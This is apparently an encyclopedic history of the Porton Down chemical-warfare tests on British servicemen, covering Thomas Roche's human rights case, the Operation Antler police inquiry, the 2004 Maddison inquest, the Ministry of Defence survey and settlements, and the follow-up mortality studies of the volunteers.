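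In January 1992 the government refused Roche a pension because nothing linked his illnesses to the tests. In August 1995, after his solicitors threatened to sue for negligence and assault, the defence secretary signed a certificate that prevented him from suing. The ministry thereby accepted that anything Roche had suffered in service was attributable to service, but not that his service had caused his illnesses. Because he still had to show that link himself, he could not draw a pension for his lung disease either.

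Parliament repealed section 10 in 1987, but not for earlier events. The MP who introduced the bill argued that it would be wrong to make servicemen liable for acts that had carried no liability at the time. He added that any cut-off for past cases would be arbitrary, and that courts could not fairly assess old claims without documents or witnesses. These points are reasonable, but the rule was hard on the volunteers because an illness caused by a chemical may take decades to appear. A man who learned in 1998 that a test in 1963 had damaged his lungs still could not sue.

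Section 10 might never have applied to Roche. In about 2004 another group, Porton Down Veterans, found two letters from 1953 in the public archives. In the later letter the Treasury Solicitor, the government's lawyer, advised that section 10 did not protect the state over Maddison's death, because civilians had given him the sarin and an experimental poison was not a military "supply". This advice may be why government lawyers had wanted to offer the family a pension. The government told the court that it had not known of the letters until February 2005. It then said that Roche could sue after all, since both civilians and servicemen seemed to have been involved in his tests.

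### A court split nine to eight

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees access to a court, but only for rights that national law recognises. The judges therefore had to decide whether section 10 had stopped Roche from enforcing a right or meant he had never had one.

British judges had already disagreed about this in the case of Matthews, a navy veteran exposed to asbestos. The High Court ruled in 2002 that he had a right to sue until the minister's certificate removed it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in 2003 that he had never had that right, because servicemen could not sue the state before 1947 and the Act of that year did not let them. They regarded the certificate as close to a formality, since ministers had always issued it when the conditions were met and its purpose was to help the man get his pension.

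The European Court of Human Rights followed the Lords by nine votes to eight and found no violation. Judge Loucaides, writing for the minority, argued that a serviceman could sue unless a politician signed a certificate, so the right existed until the politician removed it. He thought the letters of 1953 supported him, because the government had taken opposite views of section 10 in similar cases and signing could not have been automatic. The majority answered that the letters only raised a doubt about whether section 10 covered Roche, which the government had now settled in his favour. The majority had the stronger historical argument, since Parliament plainly did not mean to let servicemen sue in 1947, but the minority's description was closer to what had happened to Roche.

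### The duty to answer a man who asks

The judges ruled unanimously for Roche on access to his records. Article 8 protects private life, and the court had held in 1998, in a case about nuclear test veterans, that a government that exposes people to hidden dangers must provide an "effective and accessible procedure" through which they can get all the relevant information. Roche did not have to prove that the tests had hurt him, because not knowing had caused him years of anxiety and the records could have either reassured him or shown him the risk. In 2004 the pensions tribunal had found, on a Leeds toxicologist's evidence, that the doses were too small to explain his lung disease, but the High Court later sent the case back for another hearing.

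The government had few reasons left for withholding Roche's records. Chisholm had written in 1998 that many records were "quite justifiably" secret for national security, but in Strasbourg the government said that "nothing of significance" had stayed secret on that ground. It also did not rely on medical confidentiality, its reason for writing to Roche's doctor instead of to him. It argued that old, scattered files were hard to find, and that Roche could get documents through the pensions tribunal, whose president could order departments to release them. The argument about the tribunal had succeeded against the nuclear veterans, who had never tried the procedure.

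Roche asked for documents in July 1999, but the tribunal's president did not learn of the request until about August 2000. The president ordered disclosure in February 2001, and the ministry released documents on five occasions up to April 2005. In August 2002 it certified nine documents as internal papers that it would not disclose, but six weeks later it released seven of them. It withheld one of the other two on security grounds and the other because releasing it required American permission. Roche caused some of the delay by taking a year to reply to one letter, and the tribunal criticised his advisers for not reading papers in time.

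Some of what the government disclosed was wrong. In March 1998 it told the court that it had sent all the relevant records it could trace, but it later found a chest X-ray and a laboratory notebook. It had also given the GF dose as 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, many times the lethal amount. The true doses in the test ranged from 0.16 to 2.84 micrograms per kilogram, so the stated figure was at least 8,800 times too high.

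The judges held that Roche should not have had to take legal action to learn about the tests done on him. The helpline did not solve the problem, because it came ten years after he started asking. Even a tribunal could not get all the papers, so a visitor to Porton Down could not count on seeing them. The judges added that the records could become scattered more easily because there was no duty to inform the men.

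The court did not require the government to seek out the volunteers, so the ruling did little for those who never thought to ask for their records. It unanimously rejected Roche's claim under Article 10, on freedom of expression, because the article does not oblige a state to spread information of its own accord.

The court awarded Roche €8,000 for his frustration, uncertainty and anxiety, and €47,000 for costs, less the legal aid he had received. It gave him nothing for lost earnings because it could not know whether better records would have proved that the tests had made him ill. His pension appeal was still undecided 14 years after he first claimed.

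## Operation Antler, the police investigation that began in 1999

Operation Antler began with a complaint from Gordon Bell, a former airman who remembered three visits to Porton Down but could get records of only one. He told police that recruiters had tricked him into the tests and that the tests had damaged his health. Wiltshire Police opened an investigation in July 1999 and soon extended it to the whole Service Volunteer Programme from 1939 to 1989. The inquiry ran for about five years, and nobody stood trial as a result.

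### Gordon Bell's complaint

Bell served as a conscript in the Royal Air Force from April 1959 to January 1961, and he volunteered while at a station on the Scottish island of Lewis. His MP, Chris Mullin, described Bell's memories of the tests in a Commons debate in March 1998 (Hansard). In a kind of gas chamber, Bell faced a jet of gas so harsh that he had to give up within a minute. Other gases left him nauseous, dizzy and weak at the knees, and after each test he pedalled a fixed bicycle with gauges attached. In the summer of 1960, staff gave him a series of injections and kept him in a hospital bed while they measured his pulse, temperature and blood pressure. This may have been the trial of pyrexal, a substance derived from salmonella, which appears in his records for that August. Bell said that he had since had a skin condition that no specialist could identify.

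Bell wanted a public inquiry, but the armed forces minister, John Reid, had rejected one as impractical so long after the event. Bell could not sue either, because Parliament had not lifted the bar on servicemen's claims for events before 1987. A criminal case was still possible, because the bar did not apply to prosecutions and English law sets no time limit for serious offences. By August 1999, according to Lashmar, detectives had interviewed Bell, who had visited Porton Down twice to see his records and compiled a dossier of the allegations. The police were also looking into the death of Ronald Maddison, which Bell had raised with them.

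*Porton Down 'knew tests could be fatal'* (Davison, 1999) said that police were reportedly investigating the deaths of 25 national servicemen, and that possible charges included corporate manslaughter. When ministers later reported on the inquiry, they mentioned only one death, Maddison's.

A team of 13 interviewed over 700 former servicemen or their relatives. The interviews covered only about 3.5 per cent of the 20,000 men who took part, and the people who came forward were more likely than the rest to be ill or angry, so the interviews could show what had gone wrong at Porton Down but not how often. *Testing Secret Agents*, a History Workshop article on the history of the tests, reports that most complaints concerned the 1950s and 1960s and that many veterans remembered their stay as relatively harmless.

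By the end of September 2001 the inquiry had cost £1,333,930, not counting the Ministry of Defence's own costs, and a Home Office grant of £870,000 covered about two thirds of this. John Denham, a Home Office minister, justified the grant by citing the "unique and extraordinary nature" of the inquiry (Hansard (2001)). By July 2003 the total had probably reached £2 million, according to BBC News' *No Porton Down charges* (2003). The Solicitor-General, one of the government's law officers, told Parliament that Ministry of Defence police officers had assisted (Hansard (2004)). This was a little awkward because the ministry was responsible for the site under investigation, though Wiltshire Police remained in charge.

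### What the police could see

In Hansard (1996), John Chisholm, the head of the defence research agency, described the records of the tests. Summary books named the men but often described a study in a single word. Exposure books added some detail for men who had received mustard gas or nerve agents. Technical reports described the trials but did not name the volunteers, and some were still secret. A volunteer who asked about his tests received only a general outline, so he had little chance of matching the records that named him with the reports that described his trial.

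The police were much better placed than veterans to investigate. When the investigation began, the defence agency said it was "more than willing" to let them use its archives from the period. They could also compare hundreds of men's memories. Unlike veterans, they could question the staff, although suspects may refuse to answer. In July 2001 Denham said that detectives were interviewing former scientists and medical staff who had conducted the trials (Hansard, 2001).

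Gerry Luckett, the senior officer in charge, also sought medical advice from a panel that included specialists in toxic chemicals, according to The Independent's *Police order tests on chemicals used on Porton Down volunteers*. He also commissioned tests on the effects of CS, pyrexal and Nonox ZA, a rubber additive that can harm the skin. These substances match those in Bell's own records. Mullin had complained that nobody had ever checked whether the Porton Down experiments did harm, and Luckett's tests partly addressed this by checking the chemicals, though not the men.

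In investigating Maddison's death, the police could work with the Wiltshire coroner, David Masters, whose predecessor had held the secret inquest of 1953. BBC News' *Porton Down scientists 'could be charged'* (2001) noted that the first coroner's report had never been released. An investigator with access to both the inquest papers and Porton Down's files could find out what the first coroner had not known. The police sent Masters a report on the death, and he asked the Attorney-General for permission to apply to the High Court for a new inquest.

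The police could not recover some records because they no longer existed. A historian told the second inquest that the RAF destroyed most service records six years after a man left, and Maddison's medical records were also gone (BBC News' *No cold cure link to Porton Down* (2004)).

### The common cold

Many of the men told the police that they had volunteered for research into the common cold. If that was true, their consent meant very little, because they had not agreed to breathe a nerve agent.

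The best evidence for the claim is that so many men made it. Mullin had read letters from, or on behalf of, eight other people about tests that spanned nearly 20 years, and found their accounts remarkably similar. Michael Paynter, who went to Porton Down in 1954 and 1955, remembered being given the same explanation as Bell, who went five years later. In April 2002 the Solicitor-General said that the claim appeared in numerous statements throughout the police files (Hansard, 2002). Luckett wrote to Bell that the police had "clearly corroborated" it.

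The police appealed for a copy of the notice that had asked for volunteers. Many men recalled seeing one, but nobody handed one in, according to 4ni's *'Insufficient evidence' for Porton Down prosecutions* (2003). John Harding, a retired Ministry of Defence civil servant, searched the official papers as a historian for the second inquest and found nothing linking Porton Down's tests with colds. Chisholm had told Parliament in 1996 that the site had never worked with the unit that researched colds.

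The Common Cold Research Unit may be part of the explanation. It was in Salisbury, a few miles from Porton Down, and openly sought volunteers. In Hansard (1964), the science minister, Quintin Hogg, said that it needed healthy people aged 18 to 50 for ten days at a time. Harding added that servicemen had taken part in influenza trials, apparently separate from Porton Down. A man might have seen a notice for the cold unit, answered one for Porton Down, and confused the two 40 years later. Newspapers had also been printing the common cold story for years before detectives asked the men what they remembered.

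But confused memories do not easily explain why men say they volunteered for cold research and were then surprised by what happened to them at Porton Down. If they are right, the confusion or deceit happened at the time, at their own bases. The recruitment system made either possible. A 1994 request for volunteers, which Chisholm reproduced for Parliament, asked for people to test "Chemical and Biological defence equipment" and told commanding officers to repeat it in their units' daily orders. Somebody at each base therefore wrote the version the men read. Since the services did their own recruiting, a clerk who had heard of the cold unit, or an officer who wanted to fill his quota, could have put colds in the notice without Porton Down's help. People often throw away old daily orders, so the failure to find such a notice proves little.

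So men at some bases were probably recruited with the cold story. The evidence that Porton Down invented the story is much weaker, and when Reid spoke of conspiracy theories, Mullin himself replied that he believed in "the cock-up theory". Over 20 years, though, some volunteers surely mentioned colds when they arrived.

The men also alleged that nobody had warned them of the risks. This was harder to prove or disprove, because most of the explanations were spoken. Reid told Mullin that written consent became common practice only in the 1980s, so for most of the period there was no form to show that a man had agreed, and no written record of what staff had left out. One former serviceman, Gerald Beach, told Lashmar that in 1950, when he was 20, staff gave him a gas mask and put him in a chamber with a cage of rabbits. By the time he came out, the rabbits were dead. Their deaths must have made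 the danger clear to him, but he could have refused only if staff had warned him beforehand.

### Eight cases, nine files and 66 volunteers

In July 2001 the police said that they had enough evidence to charge up to five retired scientists. Luckett's letter to Bell, which the press obtained that summer, seemed to support this, but he had not said that he could prove a case against anyone. The Independent quoted him as writing that it was "apparent that a criminal offence of administering a noxious substance" had been committed. *MoD scientists may be prosecuted over secret medical tests* (Sengupta, 2001) quoted the words that came before, "On the face of the allegation you have made", which meant that Bell's account described a crime if it was true. Luckett reportedly also wrote of "strong corroborative evidence", so he believed much of the account.

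From September 2001 the police sent files in stages to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which decides whether to bring criminal charges in England and Wales. The published figures appear to differ. 4ni reported in July 2003 that the police had selected 25 cases for further investigation and sent eight to the CPS. LCCSA's *MoD scientists will not face charges for human experiments* (2006), a press report reprinted by an association of London solicitors, reported nine files covering 66 people tested and 11 suspects, two of whom had died during the investigation.

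The ninth file was probably the case still open in July 2003. Hazel Blears, a Home Office minister, said that month in Hansard (2003) that inquiries were continuing "in one further case", and the prosecutor received the last evidence on it in November 2004. The other difference arises because one file could cover several volunteers. Nine files for 66 people is about seven people per file, so a file probably covered a group of men from the same trial or with the same suspect.

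The Independent's *Porton Down scientists escape charges for poisoning soldiers* quotes the CPS as referring to "a number of sample cases". The prosecutors therefore never ruled on most of the complaints. The 66 were fewer than one in ten of the people who had been in contact with the police.

### Two decisions not to prosecute

On 7 July 2003 the CPS told the 66 volunteers by letter that there was not enough evidence to prosecute, and it announced the decision publicly the next day. It gave its reasons on 18 December in individual letters that discussed the evidence in each man's case and his medical history.

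Prosecutors apply two tests, according to a CPS lawyer's review of an unrelated case published by the Gosport Independent Panel, an inquiry into deaths at a hospital. They first ask whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction, meaning that a jury is more likely than not to convict. If there is, they then ask whether a trial is in the public interest. The Porton Down files failed the first test, so the suspects' age and the time that had passed were not formally grounds for deciding against prosecution, although both had weakened the evidence.

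Luckett had cited section 24 of the Offences Against the Person Act 1861, which makes it a crime to unlawfully give someone a noxious substance with intent to "injure, aggrieve or annoy". The scientists had certainly given men noxious substances, but prosecutors would also have had to show which scientist had done it, what he had intended, and that the volunteer had not validly consented. The cold story was of limited help to prosecutors. If a clerk on the Isle of Lewis had deceived Bell, the scientist who later exposed him to gas could say he had believed Bell was a willing volunteer.

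Bell's case shows how little evidence there was to put before a jury. The records of his one documented visit noted no reaction to the rubber patches, British police used CS themselves, and the pyrexal gave him no symptoms, according to Reid. A jury would have had to believe Bell's memory of 1960 over a written record, and a defendant could have countered with his own memory. Many potential witnesses were dead or frail, and a scientist who was 30 when Maddison died would have been 80 by the time of the decision.

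Bell was "absolutely outraged" and said he had lots of witnesses. Ken Earl, who chaired a support group of 438 veterans and relatives, said they had expected the decision. Statewatch's *Cover-up over Porton Down "volunteer" sarin experiments* reported that the veterans were challenging it and calling for a public inquiry.

Kate Leonard, the senior prosecutor, later said she had not waited for the new inquest into Maddison's death because some of the suspects were old and in failing health, and she thought it proper to tell them her decision. She promised to review it after the inquest. In November 2004 the inquest jury returned a verdict of unlawful killing. This verdict means that a criminal act or omission caused the death, but it does not identify who was responsible.

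Leonard reviewed the inquest evidence and recent court rulings on consent. One of these was probably Dica (2004), in which the Court of Appeal held that agreeing to sex is not the same as agreeing to the risk of HIV. That reasoning favoured the veterans, who had agreed to something much milder than what was done to them. But on 12 June 2006 the CPS announced that there was "still insufficient evidence" to prosecute anyone. Leonard had reached the same view of the case left open in 2003.

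A jury had found a crime for which nobody would face trial. This was possible because an inquest jury did not have to decide who was responsible, although at that time it had to be as sure of unlawful killing as a criminal jury has to be of guilt. At Porton Down, one person might choose the dose, another approve the series and a third apply the drops. A criminal court would have had to convict a particular person for his own part, on evidence that his lawyers could challenge.

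### What the inquiry achieved

Much of what the police learned stayed private. The CPS placed a general account of the evidence, the law and its conclusions in the House of Commons Library, but it treated the letters to the volunteers as private correspondence. When someone later asked the CPS about the effects of tests in around 1960 and the scope for prosecuting staff, it refused under a rule that lets public bodies turn down requests that would cost too much to answer. *Attorney General's Office* (ICO, 2010) records that the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces freedom of information law, upheld the refusal but found that the CPS had at first failed in its duty to help the person refine the request.

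The inquiry did help the volunteers who had come forward. Each of the 66 received a written explanation of the evidence in his case, which most veterans had never had from Porton Down. The chief constable, Elizabeth Neville, also wrote to more than 700 veterans or next of kin about the outcome. Lawyers for some of the men believed they could use the police evidence in a civil claim, where a claimant only has to show that his case is more likely than not to be true. In 2001, while detectives were still at work, the Ministry of Defence began a historical survey of the tests in response to veterans' concerns, according to the law firm Leigh Day's *Porton Down tests declared unethical* (2006).

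The police achieved most in Maddison's case, where they had the best evidence, with a known date, a known dose and living witnesses. In April 2002 the Attorney-General gave the coroner permission to apply to the High Court, and detectives continued their inquiries on the coroner's behalf to support the application (Hansard (2002)). Later that year Lord Woolf, the Lord Chief Justice, quashed the verdict of misadventure and ordered a new inquest, on the ground that "justice requires that these matters are properly investigated".

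## The second inquest, the official survey and compensation

David Masters, the Wiltshire coroner, needed the Attorney-General's consent before he could ask the High Court to quash the 1953 verdict on Ronald Maddison. According to Hansard (2002), he asked for the decision to be delayed until the Attorney-General could see the evidence of a witness whom investigators had only recently found.

Lord Woolf and Mrs Justice Hallett quashed the verdict on 18 November 2002. The High Court rarely orders a second inquest so long after a death. The summary of the ruling, *In re Maddison (Deceased)*, gives three reasons, which the judges thought sufficient together. The first coroner had not known material facts, he had sat in secret, and much of the paperwork still existed. The surviving paperwork mattered because a new jury could hardly do better than the first coroner without it.

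Gordon (2002), in *New inquest to be held on airman in 1953 gas tests*, reported that the Ministry of Defence did not oppose the application. Her article also shows that details of the story had become confused after 49 years of secrecy. In it, Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP who had campaigned for the servicemen since 1967, said that Maddison had been injected and had received £15 and 14 days' leave. Later accounts say that he received 15 shillings and a three-day pass, and that the liquid was dripped onto cloth.

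### Six months in Trowbridge

The new inquest opened on 5 May 2004. Chemistry World reported at the time that police expected it to last six to eight weeks, but it took six months. Ten jurors heard about 100 witnesses over 50 to 66 days (counts differ). They returned a verdict of unlawful killing on 15 November, after less than five hours of discussion.

Inquest juries do not give reasons, so the best clue to this jury's thinking is how it worded the cause of Maddison's death. The University of Kent's *Cold War at Porton Down* quotes it as the "application of a nerve agent in a non-therapeutic experiment". The official cause in 1953 had been asphyxia, with no mention of sarin. "Non-therapeutic" means that the test could not benefit the participant's health. A doctor may give a patient a dangerous drug because the illness is worse, but Maddison was healthy and stood to gain only his pay and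 a few days' leave.

The most damaging evidence was probably that the scientists had already had warnings. John Patrick Kelly fell into a coma on 27 April 1953, and on 4 May, two days before Maddison's test, an identical test produced an adverse blood result in one serviceman. The ministry admitted the 4 May result five weeks after the verdict, in a statement printed in Hansard (2004), but the jury had very probably heard about it. The ministry did not specify the result, but staff were tracking cholinesterase, so the man's level had presumably fallen sharply.

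Continuing the tests after the result of 4 May is harder to excuse than continuing them after Kelly's coma. After the coma, the scientists cut the dose by a third and could believe that they had dealt with the problem. The 4 May result was a warning at the new dose, from the measurement they had chosen to rely on. It also weakens the finding of Porton Down's own court of inquiry that Maddison died of "personal idiosyncrasy". A single bad reaction might be explained that way, but Maddison's was the second in three days.

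The Independent's *Porton Down volunteer 'unlawfully killed'* reported that an expert told the jury the scientists had been "acting on the edge of their knowledge" and had exposed the men to "uncontrollable danger". It also reported evidence from witnesses that staff had been unable to cope when Maddison collapsed. This evidence counted against the planning of the test as well as its conduct, because people who give men nerve agents should expect to need an emergency routine.

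The evidence on consent was much less clear, partly because Maddison could not testify about what he had believed. Other veterans told the jury that they had answered notices about research into the common cold, but the ministry's historian had found no such link.

### Two kinds of manslaughter

The ministry first responded that the verdict had no implications for other volunteers, although some 600 former servicemen had already lodged claims with lawyers. Maddison's sister, Lillias Craik, wanted an apology. She told the Guardian that the authorities "have said nothing about it ever since" (quoted by the World Socialist Web Site, 2004).

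On 20 December 2004 Ivor Caplin, a defence minister, wrote to the family's solicitors to apologise because staff had gone ahead with the test on 6 May despite the result two days earlier. He called this negligence and said that the ministry would look favourably on a claim for compensation. The next day ministers told Parliament about the letter and, in the same short statement, announced that they would challenge the verdict in court.

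The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because English law has more than one kind of manslaughter. A person commits gross negligence manslaughter by causing a death through a breach of a duty of care so bad that it is criminal. Unlawful act manslaughter requires a separate, dangerous crime, such as an assault, that causes the victim's death. Consent is central to the second kind, because whether putting sarin on Maddison's arm was an assault probably depends on whether he had validly agreed to the test. But scientists can be grossly negligent even towards a man who has validly agreed.

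Masters had let the jury consider both kinds of manslaughter. The ministry argued that he had been "wrong in law" to include unlawful act manslaughter, according to 4ni's *MoD wins right to challenge Porton Down case* (2005). The question mattered to many more people than the Maddisons. A finding of negligence on 6 May 1953 would have applied to one test, or at most one series of tests. But if a jury found that a man had not consented because staff had kept the truth from him, hundreds of others could make the same claim.

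In April 2005 Mr Justice Collins allowed the challenge to go ahead but warned that the ministry might still lose. He delayed the permission until 20 May so that the family could decide whether to fight the case. Masters asked the court to limit his legal costs, but it refused in *Regina (Ministry of Defence) v Wiltshire and Swindon Coroner* (2005) because his local authority would cover him if he had acted properly.

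### The agreement of February 2006

The challenge was never fully argued, because the two sides presented a deal to the High Court on 13 February 2006, the day set for the hearing. *MoD reaches deal on nerve gas death* (Judd, 2006) reported that the deal infuriated veterans. The ministry accepted the verdict of unlawful killing on the basis of "gross negligence" in the "conduct and planning" of the experiment. In exchange, the court removed the finding of unlawful act manslaughter, which rested on a failure to obtain consent. The ministry maintained that there was "insufficient evidence" that Maddison had not consented, and it did not have to show that he had.

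A court can change the wording of an inquest verdict, but under an earlier ruling judges had to use this power only with extreme caution. The judges in *Ministry of Defence v Her Majesty’s Coroner for Wiltshire and Swindon* (2006) were satisfied that the change was justified because there had already been a full investigation and the finding of unlawful killing would stand. They saw little use in looking further into consent.

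Eric Gow, who chaired a veterans' group, had taken part in tests with mustard gas and LSD. The veterans said the deal "smothers" the evidence on consent, according to Statewatch's *UK* (2006). The judges said they recognised the strength of feeling but did not see "sufficient public interest" in a further assessment.

The judges were right that more hearings would probably not have settled what Maddison knew, since he was dead, his medical records were gone, and six months of evidence had not settled it. Their view that the public had little interest in the answer is less convincing. Hundreds of living men said that they too had agreed to something other than what happened to them, and they could still give evidence. Their claims later ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on their consent either.

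In May 2006 the ministry paid the family £100,000, which eight relatives shared, according to AFP's *Britain pays out over British servicemans nerve gas tests* (2006). In 1953 Maddison's father had received £40 towards the funeral. A month after the 2006 payment, the Crown Prosecution Service confirmed that it would not prosecute anyone. The ministry had accepted that gross negligence killed Maddison, but no one had established whose negligence it was.

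### The Historical Survey

While lawyers argued over one death, the ministry was writing a history of the whole test programme. In November 2000 Lewis Moonie, a defence minister, told Parliament that there were "no plans for a further independent investigation" beyond the police one (Hansard, 2000). Six months later he announced a "comprehensive survey" by the ministry's own officials.

The officials were to list what substances Porton Down had tested between 1939 and 1989, on how many men and by what method. They were also to look for evidence of how recruiters described the programme, how staff judged and explained the risks, and whether they obtained consent. Moonie said in Hansard (2001) that the survey would compare all this with the ethical guidelines of the time. Sir Ian Kennedy, an authority on medical ethics at University College London, would supervise, and the ministry promised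 to publish the findings.

In June 2001 only one official was doing the work, in a unit set up to deal with the illnesses of Gulf War veterans, with no fixed budget and a completion date of summer 2002, according to replies to the MP Matthew Taylor in Hansard (2001). Two weeks later Moonie said he planned to add one more person. The police had 13 people on the same subject. Taylor also asked whether former volunteers could describe their experiences in a public forum. Moonie replied that they could not, but that they were free to send in their recollections however they liked (Hansard, 2001).

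The ministry published the survey on 14 July 2006, four years later than planned. Part of the delay may have been tactical. The police inquiry, the inquest and the court challenge all overlapped with the work, and the survey came out a month after the prosecutors' final decision. The ministry did not give this as a reason, and the workload alone could easily explain the delay, since two officials had 50 years of archives to read.

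The ministry stressed in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2006) that the people who wrote the survey had never had professional contact with Porton Down. Staff there had explained scientific points, such as how doses were measured, but had no say in the scope, the choice of documents or the editing. This addresses the concern that Porton Down was judging its own conduct, but not the larger concern that the ministry was judging its own while facing claims from hundreds of veterans. Kennedy's assessment, at the end of the survey, is therefore the most useful part.

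### "Serious departures" and the "highest ethical standards"

Kennedy found that most of the tests had met the standards of their day, but that a small number, spread over several decades, were "serious departures" from what the scientists should have done. Five days before Kennedy's findings were published, Elliott (2006) reported in *Chemical warfare*, based on a leak, that at least five sets of trials had fallen short of the standards.

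Kennedy's list included the trials of liquid nerve agents on skin between 1951 and 1953, in which Maddison died. In another trial, staff gave men a potentially lethal dose of VX, a nerve agent that is more poisonous than sarin and passes easily through the skin. A 1951 study used a nerve agent whose lethal dose nobody had yet worked out. The agent was probably GD, or soman, because Leigh Day, which acted for many of the veterans, reported that Kennedy criticised tests with it. In a trial of protective underwear, mustard gas severely injured the genitals of six soldiers, and Kennedy did not think the men had given real consent. He also listed the wartime test in which staff gave men and rabbits an unknown substance from captured German shells.

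In at least three of these dangerous tests, the scientists either did not know the lethal dose for a man or had good reason to think they were close to it. Kennedy described scientists at the edge of their knowledge, in almost the same words as the expert at the inquest.

Kennedy was less severe about a much larger group of experiments. From the 1950s to the 1970s, staff exposed men's eyes to sarin vapour to study how it shrinks the pupils. He put a "question mark" over these tests and wrote that some might see them as "too great a step into the unknown". His hedging was reasonable, because a low dose of vapour that blurs a man's sight for a few days is much less dangerous than 200 milligrams of liquid sarin on the arm.

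The ministry told Parliament that it would not summarise Kennedy's assessment, in case it accidentally changed his meaning. It then picked out four of his points: there had been serious departures, they were few, the reader should remember the Second World War and the Cold War, and the nation owed "a very great debt of gratitude" to the volunteers and the scientists. It did not say which trials involved serious departures, so MPs had to read the survey to find out.

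Kennedy's finding is hard to reconcile with what the government says today. Dstl says on its website that Porton Down "always" ran the programme to "the highest ethical standards of the day". It first published this claim in 2016, ten years after the survey, and kept it when it last updated the page in April 2025. The historian writing for History Workshop had pointed out the claim before that update.

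Kennedy criticised only a handful of trials out of hundreds, which would justify saying that Porton Down usually met the standards of the day, but not that it always did. The words "of the day" do not make the sentence accurate, because Kennedy judged the scientists by the standards of their own time. The same web page reports the verdict of unlawful killing two paragraphs further down. In 2006 the ministry accepted that gross negligence was the reason for that verdict, and no code of ethics in 1953 allowed it.

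### £3 million for 360 men

Other volunteers had few ways to get money from the state. They could claim a war pension if they linked their illness to their service, but hardly any tried. Porton Down volunteers made 31 claims between February and May 2001 (Hansard, 2001), and the total had reached only 41 by the end of March 2002 (Hansard, 2002). There are no earlier figures because the pensions agency had not counted volunteers separately.

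In February 2006 the ministry reached individual settlements with three former servicemen over LSD tests in 1953 and 1954, paying each man less than £10,000 without admitting liability. Gow, who was 19 when he took part, told Elliott that staff handed out the drug in sherry glasses and that he then saw "Catherine wheels explode on the floor". According to Elliott, the Secret Intelligence Service, Britain's foreign spy agency, ran the trial.

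The larger claim was a group action for 360 veterans, whose solicitors sent the ministry a letter of claim on 8 March 2007. Servicemen still could not normally sue over events before 1987, but in the Thomas Roche case the government had conceded that this bar might not cover tests in which civilians had taken part. The agreement over Maddison's death also helped, since the ministry had accepted gross negligence in at least one experiment. The defence minister Derek Twigg told an MP, in a letter later released by the Ministry of Defence (2016), that 244 of the veterans claimed for short-term illnesses and 116 for long-term ones. Most of the claims concerned nerve agents, mustard gas or riot control agents such as tear gas.

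The two sides went to mediation, and Twigg announced the result on 31 January 2008. The ministry would pay £3 million "in full and final settlement" of all the group's claims, without admitting liability. Split equally among the 360 men, this is about £8,300 each. Irwin Mitchell's *MoD Compensation claim* reported shortly before the announcement that about 90 per cent of the men had agreed to accept that sum and an apology. If every man received the same amount, one with a lifelong illness got no more than one who had been sick for a week.

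£8,300 is little compensation for a ruined lung, but it may have been a fair settlement for a weak case. Most of the men would have had to prove what staff had given them, often from a single line in a summary book, and that it had caused an illness decades later. A court might have awarded them nothing. They also settled before the results of the main study of deaths and cancer among the volunteers were known. The ministry, which was funding the study, had expected results in 2007, but they did not appear until 2009. A man who settled in 2008 kept his money whatever the results showed, but could not claim more if they supported his case.

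The settlement covered only the men in the group. A volunteer who had never contacted a solicitor, or who had not connected his bad health with Porton Down, had no fund to apply to. Leigh Day's *Porton Down Veterans* says that about 300 more men received compensation in a second round, which ended in December 2010. History Workshop puts the total at about 670 people, or roughly one in 30 of those who took part between 1939 and 1989.

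Twigg's apology covered everyone, but he worded it carefully. He said in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2008) that the country's security had rested on the trials and that new threats had often forced the scientists to work fast. The government accepted that there "may have been shortcomings" and that "the life or health of participants may have been put at risk". It apologised to those "who may have been affected".

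By 2008 the word "may" understated what the ministry knew, though cautious wording made sense while it had more claims to settle. A man had died, the ministry had admitted gross negligence, and its own survey had identified trials in which scientists gave men doses that could have killed them. Caplin's 2004 letter to the Maddisons was a much better apology because he stated what the staff had done and what they had known at the time.

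The veterans had also asked for a public inquiry. After the inquest verdict the Maddisons' solicitor, Alan Care, called for one that would cover all the men who had been to Porton Down, and Ken Earl of the veterans' support group was still asking in July 2006. The government never held one. It apologised to the 20,000 in a written statement that no minister read aloud.

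## What the long-term health studies found

When the 360 veterans settled with the Ministry of Defence in 2008, nobody knew whether men who had been to Porton Down died earlier than other servicemen, because nobody had tracked the volunteers after they left the forces. The ministry had commissioned a study in 2001, according to *Reconstructing exposures from the UK chemical warfare agent human research programme* (Keegan, Nieuwenhuijsen and colleagues, 2007). A team led from Oxford published the first results in March 2009, and a second team, led from King's College London, later extended the follow-up to the end of 2019. Both teams found that the volunteers had no more cancer overall than similar men but died at a rate about 6 per cent higher, and neither could tell whether the chemicals were the reason.

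### Doses from 97 experiment books

Porton Down staff had judged a study of all the volunteers impractical because the older records were thin, but the experiment books turned out to hold far more. Keegan and colleagues went through every entry in 97 of them. For each test from April 1941 onward, they recorded the date and the chemical. For blistering agents and nerve agents, they also recorded the dose, whether it reached the man through his skin or his lungs, what protection he had, and how his body reacted. They linked 17,303 men to specific tests. The study leaves out the first volunteers of the war because staff began routinely recording service numbers only in April 1941, and the researchers could not find a man's personnel file without one.

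The books give the dose of sarin vapour as its concentration in the air multiplied by the minutes a man spent in it, so fifteen minutes in air containing one milligram per cubic metre is a dose of 15. *Sarin exposures in a cohort of British military participants* (Keegan, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reported a median dose of 12.8 for men who breathed sarin. Of the breathing tests in which staff measured the enzyme cholinesterase in the red blood cells, half cut its activity by 41 per cent or more. The largest fall after a skin test was 99 per cent.

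The Porton Down books contain much better data than researchers usually have on nerve agents. Researchers studying Gulf War veterans had to guess who had been exposed to sarin, either from maps of where a plume might have drifted or from what soldiers remembered years later. But the books are incomplete, and the team could work out a total dose for only 70 per cent of the men tested with sarin.

The ministry paid for the study through the Medical Research Council, a public funding body. The ministry saw the 2009 paper on deaths before publication so that it could comment on facts, but it had no part in the analysis. Its employees copied out the air force and navy personnel files. The researchers trained them and checked their work.

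### A neighbour for every volunteer

*Mortality in British military participants in human experimental research*, an Oxford-led study by Venables, Brooks and colleagues, found that the volunteers' death rate was 12 per cent lower than the general public's. This does not show that the tests were harmless, because the forces turn away unfit recruits. Servicemen who had never been to Porton Down had a death rate 18 per cent below the public's. Comparing the volunteers only with the public would have missed the gap between them and other servicemen.

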